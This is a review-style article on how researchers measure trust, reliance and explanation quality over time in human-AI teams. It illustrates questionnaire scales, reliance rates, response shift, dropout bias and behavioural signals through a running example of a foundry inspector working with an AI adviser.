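# Measuring trust and explanation quality over time in human-AI teams

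## What trust and explanation quality are, and why one measurement is not enough

Research on trust in human-AI teams draws on psychology, engineering and computer science. Researchers study how much people depend on the AI systems they work with, and whether that dependence fits what the systems can do. The field grew out of earlier work on autopilots, ship navigation and automated factories. Researchers also study explanations, because designers hope that users who know why a system gave its advice will judge better when to follow it.

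Suppose an inspector in a foundry checks X-ray images of metal castings for cracks. She records a verdict, pass or reject. An AI adviser then shows its own verdict with a short explanation, and she may change her answer. After six months of this, she rates her trust in the adviser on a questionnaire at 5 out of 7. We can't tell from this rating how her trust changed over that time. It may have stayed at 5 throughout, or it may have climbed to 7, collapsed in the third month when the adviser passed a run of cracked castings, and then partly recovered. We also can't tell whether she followed the adviser when it was right, or whether she still reads the explanations.

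Measuring trust only at the end of a task can mislead. In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) asked 15 people to label an interview transcript with the help of a program that learned from their corrections, and collected trust ratings at intervals during the 60 to 90 minutes of work. Trust rose and then returned to its starting level among participants who saw explanations, and declined among those who saw none. The researchers write that they could easily have concluded that explanations had no effect if they had used only the final questionnaire. The study is weak evidence about explanations, because it had so few participants and found no statistically significant difference in overall trust between the groups, but it is better evidence for measuring trust more than once.

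Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, proposed recording trust throughout the work and averaging the resulting curve. This average captured trust across the whole experience better than the usual rating at the end did. But an average discards the order of events, which can matter. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. A rating taken just after a failure will probably be lower than one taken a few trials earlier, even if the aid's overall record has hardly changed.

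### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most common definition of trust in this research comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An inspector who could easily check the inside of every casting would not need to trust anybody, because the inspector would know whether each one was sound.

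Lee and See treat trust as an attitude in a chain they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour, the observable act of following the system's advice or letting it act. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People may also accept advice despite reservations about the system, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

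In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. People who say they rely on a system do follow it more, but a researcher who has only their statements will often predict their behaviour wrongly.

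A system's trustworthiness is how capable and reliable it is on the task at hand. Calibrated trust matches that level, overtrust exceeds it, and distrust falls below it. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of overtrust. Its crew relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

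Calibration is hard to measure because a trust rating of 5 out of 7 and an accuracy of 93% are not on the same scale. Researchers can more easily test whether trust changes when reliability changes. Lee and See define resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and temporal specificity as how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Measuring either requires more than one trust rating, along with a record of the system's performance. If the foundry's supplier installs a worse model one night, the inspector's trust rating can stay at 5 while calibrated trust becomes overtrust.

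### What experience can change

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a paper also called *Trust in automation*, reviewed 101 papers containing 127 studies and sorted the variation in people's trust into three layers. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, described what influences each layer.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It is relatively stable and is influenced by age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on current conditions, including external ones such as task difficulty, workload and risk, and internal ones such as the person's mood, attention, self-confidence and knowledge of the domain. Learned trust is based on the user's experience of the system's performance.

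Months of work with one adviser affect learned trust most directly. They also affect situational trust indirectly, because practice makes the user more expert and more confident. Disposition should change least, though even it is only relatively stable. Lee and See report that a well-known questionnaire on the disposition to trust other people had a test-retest reliability of 0.56 over seven months, so a fair number of respondents changed rank, some no doubt because of measurement error.

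A trust rating mixes all three layers. If the inspector's score drops from 5 to 4 between March and April, the adviser may have made mistakes, or the foundry may have doubled her workload. A second rating reveals the change, but to explain it, a researcher also needs to know about the working conditions and the adviser's errors in both months.

The same trust score can mean different things at different times. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on: the system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Field research on operators adapting to computerised plants found that their trust began with trial and error, then came from understanding how the technology worked, and ended in something like faith. An operator may therefore rate trust at 5 in the first month because the system has been right so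 far, and give the same rating in the sixth month because they know how it works. The basis matters because trust tends to be volatile when it rests on only one kind of information, and tends to survive a day of poor performance when it rests on several.

### Explanations and their quality

*Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) defines an explanation as information about the rationale behind an action or decision, generally given afterwards, that should improve the other party's understanding. Explainability is a system's ability to supply such explanations. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model gets from input to output without a separate explanation. A short list of rules can be interpretable, but a large neural network usually is not, so its explanations have to come from an additional method and may misdescribe what the network did.

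Explanation quality here has three parts. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes how the system actually works, understanding is what users take from it, and usefulness is how much it helps them decide. An explanation can do well on one and badly on another. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, explained its conclusions by printing the chain of rules it had applied, so its explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful. The National Academies say such traces improved trust and insight but were unsatisfactory because they rested on a narrow idea of what people want from an explanation.

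Trust cannot substitute for any of the three. Some studies that the National Academies cite found that explanations raised trust, and risked over-reliance, even when they gave users no meaningful new information.

Two of the parts depend on the user, who changes over time. A paragraph on how the adviser tells a crack from a shadow may teach the inspector a lot in her first week but nothing in her twentieth. Meanwhile, she builds a mental model of how the adviser works and when it fails. The National Academies expected people to have trouble keeping their mental models accurate, because systems that learn keep changing after users have formed a view of them. Repeated measurement of explanation quality therefore has to check both whether the system's explanations are still faithful after an update and whether the user's mental model still matches the system.

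### What users say, what they do, and under what conditions

Users give both overt and implicit feedback. Overt feedback is what they deliberately tell the system or the researcher, such as ratings, questionnaire answers and requests for more detail. Implicit feedback is what they reveal without meaning to report anything, such as choices, delays, checks, gaze and heart rate. Tutul, Nirjhar and Chaspari (2024) used both kinds in *Investigating Trust in Human-AI Collaboration for a Speech-Based Data Analytics Task*. People with a background in psychology estimated speakers' anxiety from recordings with the help of an AI system. These participants' questionnaire answers correlated positively with how often they agreed with the system. Trust rose over time, with brief dips after the system made an error.

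Agreement is a rough measure, however, because two parties can agree without either relying on the other. Overt and implicit measures can also respond to different things. Tutul and colleagues describe an experiment in which a more human-like computer partner raised participants' reported trust but did not change their behaviour, so a researcher who used only the questionnaire would have judged the design a success.

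Each of these signals has to be interpreted in context, meaning the conditions under which it was measured: the task, the stakes, the workload, the system's recent record and the user's expertise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives an everyday example. People are less likely to accept wrong advice when a mistake would mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when it would mean misjudging the mood of a tweet. Similarly, if the inspector checks garden furniture in spring and aircraft parts in summer, she may rely less on the adviser in summer because of what she is inspecting, not because of anything the adviser did.

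Some designers want the system itself to use this evidence. An adaptive explanation changes in content, form or timing based on what the system has learned about the user. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, adds supporting reasons when trust is low. A poor measurement does more harm in such a system than when it is only reported in a paper, because the system acts on it.

### Counting reliance

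Because the inspector commits to a verdict before she sees the adviser's, a researcher can count how often the advice changes her mind. Cases where the two agree from the start say little, since she would probably have given the same answer alone. That leaves the initial disagreements. Suppose the foundry cuts the disputed castings open, so that the right answer becomes known. Let *R* be the number of disagreements in which the system was right, and *r* the number of those in which the user switched to its answer. Let *W* and *w* be the corresponding numbers for disagreements in which the system was wrong. Then:

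- switch rate = (*r* + *w*) / (*R* + *W*)
- under-reliance = (*R* − *r*) / *R*
- over-reliance = *w* / *W*

Under-reliance is the share of right advice that the user does not switch to, and over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that she does. For example, suppose the user disagrees with the advice 12 times in each of two months.

| | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the system was right | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
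| Switches when the system was wrong | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Switch rate | 75% | 75% |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 0% |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 25% |
| Correct final verdicts | 7 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Over the month, the inspector became much better at telling good advice from bad, and her final verdicts on the disputed castings went from little better than chance to nearly always correct. Her switch rate stayed the same because she switched to a right answer two more times and to a wrong answer two fewer times, so the rate alone does not show her improvement.

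Experiments give practical reasons to measure the two error rates separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led participants to follow right advice more often than explanations that only pointed to features of the case. They also made participants worse at rejecting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. The intervals around both effects were wide, with the second running from 1.0 to 24.6%, but one effect was beneficial and the other harmful, which a combined score would have hidden. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on following advice did not differ measurably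 between right and wrong advice. When a system is right more often than wrong, a general rise in compliance will improve the total even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong.

Published figures should be compared with care, because papers use the same names for different formulas. Raees and Papangelis divide both kinds of error by all initial disagreements. By their definition, the inspector's over-reliance in month one is 3 out of 12, or 25%, whereas the formula above gives 75%. They also describe two measures used in about ten of the 22 studies. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which users who were wrong at first adopt correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which users who were right at first keep their answer despite wrong advice. When a task has only two possible answers, these equal 100% minus under-reliance and 100% minus over-reliance,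 as defined above. This no longer holds with three or more possible answers, because the user and the system can disagree and both be wrong.

Small numbers are a harder problem to solve. A good adviser is seldom wrong, so over-reliance has to be measured from few cases. The inspector's over-reliance fell from 3 of 4 cases to 1 of 4, but Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.49, which means a gap at least that large would occur about half the time by chance. Even two months of figures could not support a firm conclusion about her.

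Disagreements may also become rarer as the inspector learns to classify castings the way the adviser does. If she has learned to overlook the defects it overlooks too, none of the three rates will include these shared mistakes.

### Why teaming raises the need

McGrath and colleagues define a human-AI team as at least one human and one autonomous machine agent that depend on each other to reach a shared objective. They add that the collaboration must extend beyond a single interaction, with each side responding to the other over time. By that definition, an experiment with one short session can study how people take advice, but it can hardly study a team.

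The National Academies made a similar complaint in a 2022 report on research needs for the US Air Force. The committee wrote that too much work treated trust as a cause of reliance in risky situations and too little treated it as a process that develops across many interactions and decisions. A team's goals can shift during an operation, and a system can encounter situations unlike those in its training. Colleagues also share their opinions of the system, so a person's trust in it may change on a day when they haven't used it. The committee called for mathematical models of how trust evolves and for measures of cooperation. It also suggested measuring distrust separately instead of as the low end of a trust scale. One reason was that when highly reliable automation fails, users' trust tends to split into two clusters, and the group average then describes very few of them.

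Four years later, Raees and Papangelis found the same gap. Most of the experiments in their review measured reliance one interaction at a time, with little attention to how it develops. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated system instead of a real one.

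## Asking users repeatedly: questionnaires and ratings

The most direct way to follow trust beyond a single interaction is to ask the same people about it again, but researchers seldom do this. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reports that 88 of the 128 most cited articles on trust in AI measured trust only once. Researchers who ask more often have to choose between a full questionnaire, a shortened one and a single rating. They also have to work out whether the same answer means the same thing in week eight as it did in week one.

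### The 12-item scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the Trust in Automation scale (TIAS) in 2000. They looked for clusters among words that people link with trust in machines and based 12 statements on those clusters. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". The other five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system".

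Jian and colleagues regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Researchers who agree with them subtract each distrust answer from 8 and average all 12 numbers. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested whether this is justified in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024). They showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos each, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other, for instance by giving wrong answers to easy questions. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, weaker than the roughly −0.95 that Jian and colleagues had found, and a statistical model with two factors fitted the answers better than a model with one. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate averages for trust and distrust.

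The evidence for two factors is not conclusive. All the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes misread negative statements, which could make those answers cluster for reasons unrelated to distrust. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two clusters, but thought the 12 answers agreed closely enough to average. Two scores are still the safer choice in a long study, because they need no extra questions and a researcher can combine them later.

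Suppose the foundry inspector comes to trust her adviser on cracks and distrust it on gas bubbles. She might average 6 on both the trust statements and the distrust statements. Her merged score would be (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12, or about 4.3. A newcomer with no opinion who answers 4 to everything would score 4.0. The two merged scores are close, even though only the inspector knows the adviser's strengths and weaknesses.

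A bored inspector who ticks 6 for every item gives the same answers as an ambivalent one. To guard against careless answers, Scharowski and colleagues added two items in which they told respondents which option to choose. A study that repeats the scale for weeks needs such checks even more.

### Three items or one

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) note in their review, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, that twelve items take long enough that researchers usually give the scale only after a block of trials or at the end of the task. McGrath and colleagues built a short form, the S-TIAS, for more frequent use. They gave the full scale to 540 people who had read short descriptions of AI systems, and checked how well each statement tracked the total score and the reader's intention to use the system. They kept three statements, which cover how confident respondents are in the assistant,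 how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. The score is the average of the three answers.

They then ran two experiments with 182 and 180 new participants in the United States. Everyone read about a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan. In the first experiment, the bad version recommended a plan with poor reception, and in the second, it put sponsored plans at the top of the list. Half of the participants answered the full scale, and half (180 people across both experiments) answered the short form, the S-TIAS. The short form's reliability, measured as Cronbach's alpha, was 0.97 in both experiments. Alpha has a maximum of 1 and rises as the answers to different items agree more closely.

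In the first experiment, the S-TIAS averaged 2.66 for the bad assistant and 5.22 for the good one, a wider gap than the full scale's 3.45 and 5.05. S-TIAS scores also predicted whether participants said they would follow the assistant's recommendation. The scores explained 23% of the variation in those intentions in the first experiment and 37% in the second, beyond what was explained by participants' age, education, gender, general tendencies to trust people and machines, and which version of the assistant they read about.

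This is good evidence that three items can replace 12 when users are asked once. It isn't evidence that they work when users are asked repeatedly, because every participant answered once, about an assistant they had only read about, and nobody had to act on an intention. Alpha measures agreement between items at one moment, so we can't infer from it that a user whose trust hasn't changed would give the same score next week. The short form also covers less, since none of its statements concerns distrust or integrity. Participants gave lower S-TIAS scores when they read about the sponsored plans, but a researcher couldn't have told from those scores alone whether participants suspected the assistant's motives or doubted its competence.

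Even three questions are too many to ask after every casting. Kohn and colleagues found that the most common measures of trust were scales that researchers had written themselves, often with a single question. They recommend taking the question from an established scale instead. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), for example, participants rated an adapted TIAS statement, "I trust the autonomous searcher", from 1 to 9 after every trial. The S-TIAS results give this approach some support. An alpha of 0.97 for three items implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them, so any one item would have ranked McGrath and colleagues' participants much as all three did.

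The best evidence that asking a single question repeatedly can track changes in trust comes from a driving simulator study. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, asked 40 drivers "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" eight times during each 15-minute drive. They heard the question over an intercom and answered aloud, so they didn't have to stop. Among drivers whose automated car swerved out of its lane early in the drive, ratings fell after the first swerve and were rising again 10 seconds after the second ended.

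| | TIAS | S-TIAS | Single rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions each time | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Suitable interval | Weeks | Days or a week | Minutes |
| Evidence of sensitivity | Separates good systems from bad ones | Separates them at least as well | Follows a fall and recovery within one drive |
| Coverage | Trust and distrust, including integrity and familiarity | Confidence, reliability and trust | Whatever the respondent takes "trust" to mean |

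The way researchers combine repeated ratings can determine the result. Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier studies that disagreed about whether early or late failures harm trust more. One used a questionnaire after the interaction and found late failures worse, perhaps because people remembered them best. The other added up ratings made during the interaction and found early failures worse. Ebinger and colleagues suspect that this total was biased because it included many low ratings from the recovery period after an early failure, but fewer after a late one, when the session ended sooner. When they compared the ratings just before and just after a failure, trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

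### One answer or the whole system

An inspector may trust her AI adviser in general but doubt its verdict on a particular blurred image. Researchers have to decide which of these attitudes to measure, and the timing of the question doesn't determine it. For example, the participants who rated the autonomous searcher after every trial were still rating the searcher as a whole.

The wording of a trust question can narrow what participants rate. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used one item on how much participants trusted the AI system and another on whether they trusted its information to be correct. A question about a single answer has to be narrower still, such as "How much do you trust this verdict?" Participants can also misread the word "system". In pilot tests for *Humans vs. Robots*, a study of pointing gestures in videos, some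 thought "the system" in the TIAS meant the stage setup, so the researchers had to replace the word.

Averaging a user's ratings of single answers doesn't measure trust in the system, because the average depends on which cases came up. Suppose the inspector gives 6 to verdicts on clear images and 3 to verdicts on blurred ones. If 80% of the images are clear in March and only 40% in April, her average drops from 5.4 to 4.2, although she trusts each kind of verdict exactly as before. Researchers can use these ratings to test resolution, in Lee and See's sense, by checking whether she gives higher ratings to the verdicts that turn out to be right. For this test, she has to rate each verdict before she learns the correct answer.

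### When the same words come to mean something else

The TIAS statement "I am familiar with the system" is almost certain to change with use. If the inspector's answer rises from 2 to 6 over eight weeks and her other answers stay the same, her average on the seven trust statements rises by 0.57 points, which a reader would mistake for growing trust. In McGrath and colleagues' data, this statement also had the weakest correlation with the total score, between 0.33 and 0.39, so a long study loses little by reporting trust both with and without it.

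Subtler changes can affect any item. Health researchers call them response shift, a problem they met when patients rated their quality of life during a long illness. The inspector's standards may rise, so that a performance she once rated 6 now gets a 5. She may change how much weight she gives to things she always cared about, for example by putting missed cracks ahead of false alarms. Or her idea of trust may grow to include something new, such as whether the supplier warns her about updates.

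Statisticians describe the same danger in terms of measurement invariance. Suppose an answer *x* to one item depends on the person's trust *T* as follows:

*x* = *a* + *bT* + *e*

Here *a* is the item's starting level, *b* is how strongly the answer responds to trust, and *e* is random error. If everyone starts rating more strictly between two surveys and *a* falls by 1, the average answer falls by 1 even though trust hasn't changed. Researchers therefore check invariance in steps, testing first whether the same items still group together, then whether *b* is unchanged, and then whether *a* is. Differences in average scores reflect differences in trust only if all three hold, at least for most items.

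*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) applied these checks to a trust scale across nationalities. The grouping and the values of *b* were the same across nationalities, but some items had different values of *a*, so people of different nationalities with the same level of trust answered those items differently. One person could also answer differently in the first week and the eighth despite having the same level of trust, and comparing nationalities can't test for that.

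Repeated ratings sometimes change in ways that are hard to interpret. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* gave participants the same trust questionnaire four times. Trust ratings fell after a block in which the robot made no errors and rose after its cues had failed. Participants may really have trusted the robot more after seeing how it failed, or they may have started judging it by a different standard. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

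A formal check needs many people. Scharowski and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 20 respondents for every quantity a model estimates. Their two-factor model of the TIAS has 25 such quantities, so it would need 500 people, far more than a foundry with 30 inspectors has. The foundry can instead ask the inspectors what they had in mind when they gave their ratings. Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How valid are trust survey measures?*, did this with open questions in a survey on trust in other people. In the final week, the foundry could also ask inspectors to rate the first week again by their present standards. If an inspector originally gave the first week a 6 but now thinks it deserved a 4, she has probably become stricter, although she may misremember that week.

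### Memory, fatigue and dropout

Someone who rated the adviser 5 last Friday may repeat the 5 because she remembers it, which makes her trust look steadier than it is. Kohn and colleagues describe a method that deliberately relies on memory, in which participants report only whether their trust has increased, decreased or stayed the same since their last report. Answering takes a moment and hardly interrupts the work. But a report of "decreased" counts the same after a trivial error as after a disastrous one, and one missed report makes the running total wrong from then on.

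Fatigue depends mostly on how many questions users have to answer. An inspector who checks 60 castings a shift and rates her trust after each one will answer 2,400 questions in eight working weeks, and she will probably stop thinking about them long before the end. Kohn and colleagues add that pausing a task for questions can change the task and worsen performance, so frequent asking may also alter the work under study.

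People who dislike a system have more reason than others to stop using it and to stop answering questions about it, so average ratings can rise even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose ten inspectors would each give the same rating in week eight as in week one. If those who gave the lowest ratings drop out before week eight, the average will be higher.

| | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
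| Inspectors who answer 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Inspectors who answer 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Answers received | 10 | 7 |
| Average trust | 4.8 | 5.6 |

The average has risen by 0.8 points, from 4.8 to 5.6, because three sceptics have left. Even if two of the six enthusiasts had lowered their ratings from 6 to 5, the average would still have risen, to 5.3. The rise disappears if the researcher compares only the seven people who answered both times, whose average is 5.6 in both weeks. But that figure describes only the people who stayed, and a manager deciding whether to keep the adviser also needs to know about those who left. Panel surveys that follow people for months have the same problem at every wave.

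Asking people about trust might also create the trust it measures, if the question prompts them to wonder for the first time whether they should trust the system. When a question changes people's behaviour, psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, looked for it among 149 people who judged patterns with advice from an AI system. They varied whether the trust questions came before the first or the second block of the task, and whether the questionnaire was long or short. Neither the timing nor the length detectably affected how often people agreed with the advice or how long they took. This is reassuring for a single session, but the experiment didn't test weekly questions over two months, which would ask people about trust many more times.

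### What dependence on self-report does to comparison

Most of what researchers know about trust in AI comes from questionnaires. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 24 (73%) measured trust only by self-report, seven combined self-report with another method, and two used behaviour alone. An earlier review of 23 studies from 2011 to 2021 found almost the same share using only self-report, 70%. The 2026 review's search terms included "trust scale", "trust questionnaire" and "trust survey", which may have tilted its sample towards self-report, but the agreement with the earlier review suggests that researchers do rely heavily on it.

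The studies also used different questionnaires. Seven of the 33 studies used the most popular one, Hoffman and colleagues' scale for explainable AI, while 15 other sources appeared in one study each. Twelve studies didn't define trust. When two such studies get different results on whether explanations raise trust, a reader can't easily tell whether the explanations or the questions caused the difference.

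Readers also can't compare scores from different scales, even when both run from 1 to 7. McGrath and colleagues' bad phone assistant scored 3.45 on the full TIAS and 2.66 on the S-TIAS, from similar people who had read the same description. A team that used the full scale in the first week and the short form afterwards could record a fall of about 0.8 points without any change in trust. Changes measured with one instrument on the same people are easier to compare across studies than absolute levels, though changes in self-reported trust can still differ from changes in behaviour.

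### A schedule for an eight-week study

The following plan would suit a group of foundry inspectors who start work with a new adviser.

| When | What researchers ask | Questions over eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | General tendency to trust machines, plus an open question on what would make or break trust | 7 |
| Every Friday | The three S-TIAS statements | 24 |
| Fridays of weeks 1, 4 and 8 | The other nine TIAS statements, plus an open question on what the inspector had in mind | 30 |
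| Two shifts a week | Trust in one verdict, for three castings a shift | 48 |
| Last Friday | The S-TIAS again, about week 1 | 3 |

This comes to 112 questions per person, under a twentieth of what a rating after every casting would require.

Researchers should measure participants' general tendency to trust machines at the start, before experience with this adviser can affect the answers. McGrath and colleagues used a six-item scale for it. The open question is modelled on *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying trust in a chatbot, which asked participants beforehand what would break or foster their trust. Researchers can later compare these predictions with the events that changed the ratings. Participants should not complete the TIAS until the end of the first week, because a person who has never used the adviser can only guess whether it is dependable.

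A weekly interval is short enough to show in which week ratings changed, and long enough for inspectors to see several hundred new verdicts and perhaps forget their last answer. No experiment has shown that seven days is the best gap. Asking at the same hour on the same day matters more than the exact interval, because a rating at the end of a hard Monday shift may differ from one on a quiet Friday for reasons unrelated to the adviser. In weeks when inspectors complete the full scale, the three S-TIAS statements should come first, so that inspectors always answer them before reading anything about deception or harm.

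A computer should choose at random which castings get the single ratings, and the question should appear before the correct verdict is known. If researchers asked only after the adviser's mistakes, the inspectors would soon learn that a question means something has gone wrong. Ebinger and colleagues avoided this problem by also asking at matching times in a drive without hazards. Researchers also need to match each rating to the right event. In the *CRiDiT* log, each record pairs the system's current behaviour with the user's previous rating, so the reaction to an error appears one record later.

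A randomly chosen third of the inspectors should skip the weekly questions between the first and last Fridays. If their final ratings and their reliance on the adviser match those of the others, the weekly questions probably did little to change either. With 30 inspectors, though, this comparison would detect only a large effect. Any questions about the explanations should be separate from the questions about trust, because an inspector can trust the adviser but find its explanations useless.

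Researchers should log every change to the model, each inspector's workload and the adviser's known errors, so they can look for the cause when a rating changes. They should also ask anyone who leaves for a final rating and a reason, and record whether that person stopped using the adviser or only stopped answering. The report should show the average for everyone who answered each week next to the average for those who answered throughout, along with the first-week ratings of the people who left.

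## Behaviour and bodily signals as implicit feedback

Weekly questionnaires leave days between answers, but the adviser's log gets a new entry with every casting, without extra work for the inspector. Kohn and colleagues list nine behavioural measures of trust in automation and four bodily ones. The hard part with all of them is inferring the cause of a signal, because workload, risk and training can lead to the same act as trust.

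### Following, overriding and delegating

The simplest record of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the system's. The switch rate is more informative because it covers only cases where the two disagreed at first. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) treats a change of mind as a sign that the user trusts the system enough to prefer its answer to her own. A user who was only guessing may also switch, so it helps to record how sure she was of her first answer.

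Kohn and colleagues distinguish acting on a system's advice from leaving the system alone while it works. Inaction is harder to interpret, because an operator who never touches an autopilot may trust it or may be too busy to watch it. Taking over is a clearer sign of distrust, because people are reluctant to switch between automatic and manual control. Even then, the user may have taken over because they have information the system lacks, such as a customer's new specification.

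Delegation is a stricter test of trust, because the user hands over a decision before seeing the system's answer. Delegation also depends on how users rate their own ability. Kohn and colleagues describe earlier work in which operators relied on automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence.

### Does behaviour agree with stated trust?

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, compared the two among 298 people, and also tested whether answering before seeing the AI's advice changes either. Participants imagined working in a university support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI adviser correctly predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes. About half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the rest answered first, then saw the prediction and gave a final answer. In each group, about half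 also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction. Participants didn't learn how they had done until the end.

Answering first had no overall effect on stated trust. Among participants who saw explanations, trust averaged 3.34 out of 5 for those who answered first and 3.09 for those who saw the prediction immediately. Without explanations, the averages were 3.20 and 3.25. A researcher who tested explanations in only one of these workflows could therefore reach a conclusion that doesn't hold in the other.

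Answering first did change participants' behaviour, multiplying their odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction by about 1.6. This measure of over-reliance includes cases in which participants would have made the same mistake alone, since the other group gave no first answer to compare. The direction of the effect is still uncertain, because an earlier experiment found that answering first reduces over-reliance, and Spillner and colleagues' result rests on the same four wrong predictions for everyone. Recording a first verdict makes the inspector's switch rate measurable, but it may also change how she uses advice. Researchers can compare her rates from month to month if the workflow stays the same, but they shouldn't assume that those rates apply to inspectors who see the adviser's verdict immediately.

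Stated trust correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in each. Spillner and colleagues conclude that stated trust and reliance are distinct and that researchers should measure both. However, the correlations may be weak partly because of noise. If every participant had a 73% chance of agreeing on every case, their agreement rates over 15 cases would still have a standard deviation of about 0.11, close to the observed 0.125. This random variation is unrelated to trust and weakens the measured correlation, so the true link could be considerably stronger than 0.25. An eight-week log with thousands of decisions would have far less of this noise.

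*The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) measured trust by whether people delegated decisions to an AI system. The 360 participants first saw five mushrooms with the system's predictions and explanations. They then saw 20 new mushrooms and could call each one edible, call it poisonous or delegate the decision without seeing the system's answer. A right answer earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost 10 points in one group and 25 in the other.

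Participants delegated only 35% of the decisions. They were wrong on 44.8% of those they kept, while the system was wrong on 19.7% of those it received. At these error rates, a participant facing the higher penalty lost about 3 points per mushroom by deciding alone and gained about 7 by delegating. The size of the penalty did not significantly affect how often people delegated. Yet stated trust rose during the test, and most participants ended with at least a tendency to trust the system. How often they had delegated explained only about 1% of the variation in their final trust ratings.

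These results don't necessarily contradict each other. A participant who keeps misjudging mushrooms has good reason to think better of the system, but may still prefer to make the choice themselves. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues describe stated trust as fragile and delegation as closer to what trust means in practice. But delegation is an imperfect measure too, because it also reflects self-confidence and the wish to stay in control.

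### Time to respond

Software can record when advice appears and when the user decides. Researchers usually count a quick acceptance as trust, assuming that a doubtful user would stop to think. With alarms, they usually count a slow reaction as trust, assuming that an operator who trusts the automation stops watching and so reacts late when it fails. Kohn and colleagues call the evidence on reaction times mixed. Researchers should decide before a study starts whether fast or slow reactions will count as trust, because otherwise they can explain any result afterwards.

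Difficult cases, tiredness and interruptions all lengthen response times. Practice shortens them, which is a particular problem in long studies. If the inspector approves advice twice as fast in June as in March, she may only have become more familiar with the interface.

### Checking advice and opening explanations

A system can log when a user opens the original data, runs a second test or looks up a source. Kohn and colleagues treat such checks as a sign of distrust. But users also weigh the time and effort of checking, which some experiments imitate with a 30-second penalty, and bored operators may check more often just because they have time. The system can't log some checks, such as when the inspector holds a casting up to the light or asks a colleague, so a fall in logged checks may only mean that she is checking in another way.

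Software can easily record when someone opens an explanation and how long it stays open, though opening an explanation isn't among Kohn and colleagues' nine behavioural measures. If explanations appear automatically, there is no click to record, and only an eye tracker can show whether anyone looked. An inspector may open an explanation because she doubts the verdict, is curious or has to justify a rejection to a customer. She may skip it out of trust or habituation, or because she already knows what it will say.

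Comparing cases where she and the adviser initially agreed with cases where they disagreed can help narrow this down. If she stops opening explanations after agreements but still opens them after disagreements, she has probably become selective. Habituation is more likely if she opens them less in both kinds of case.

### Gaze

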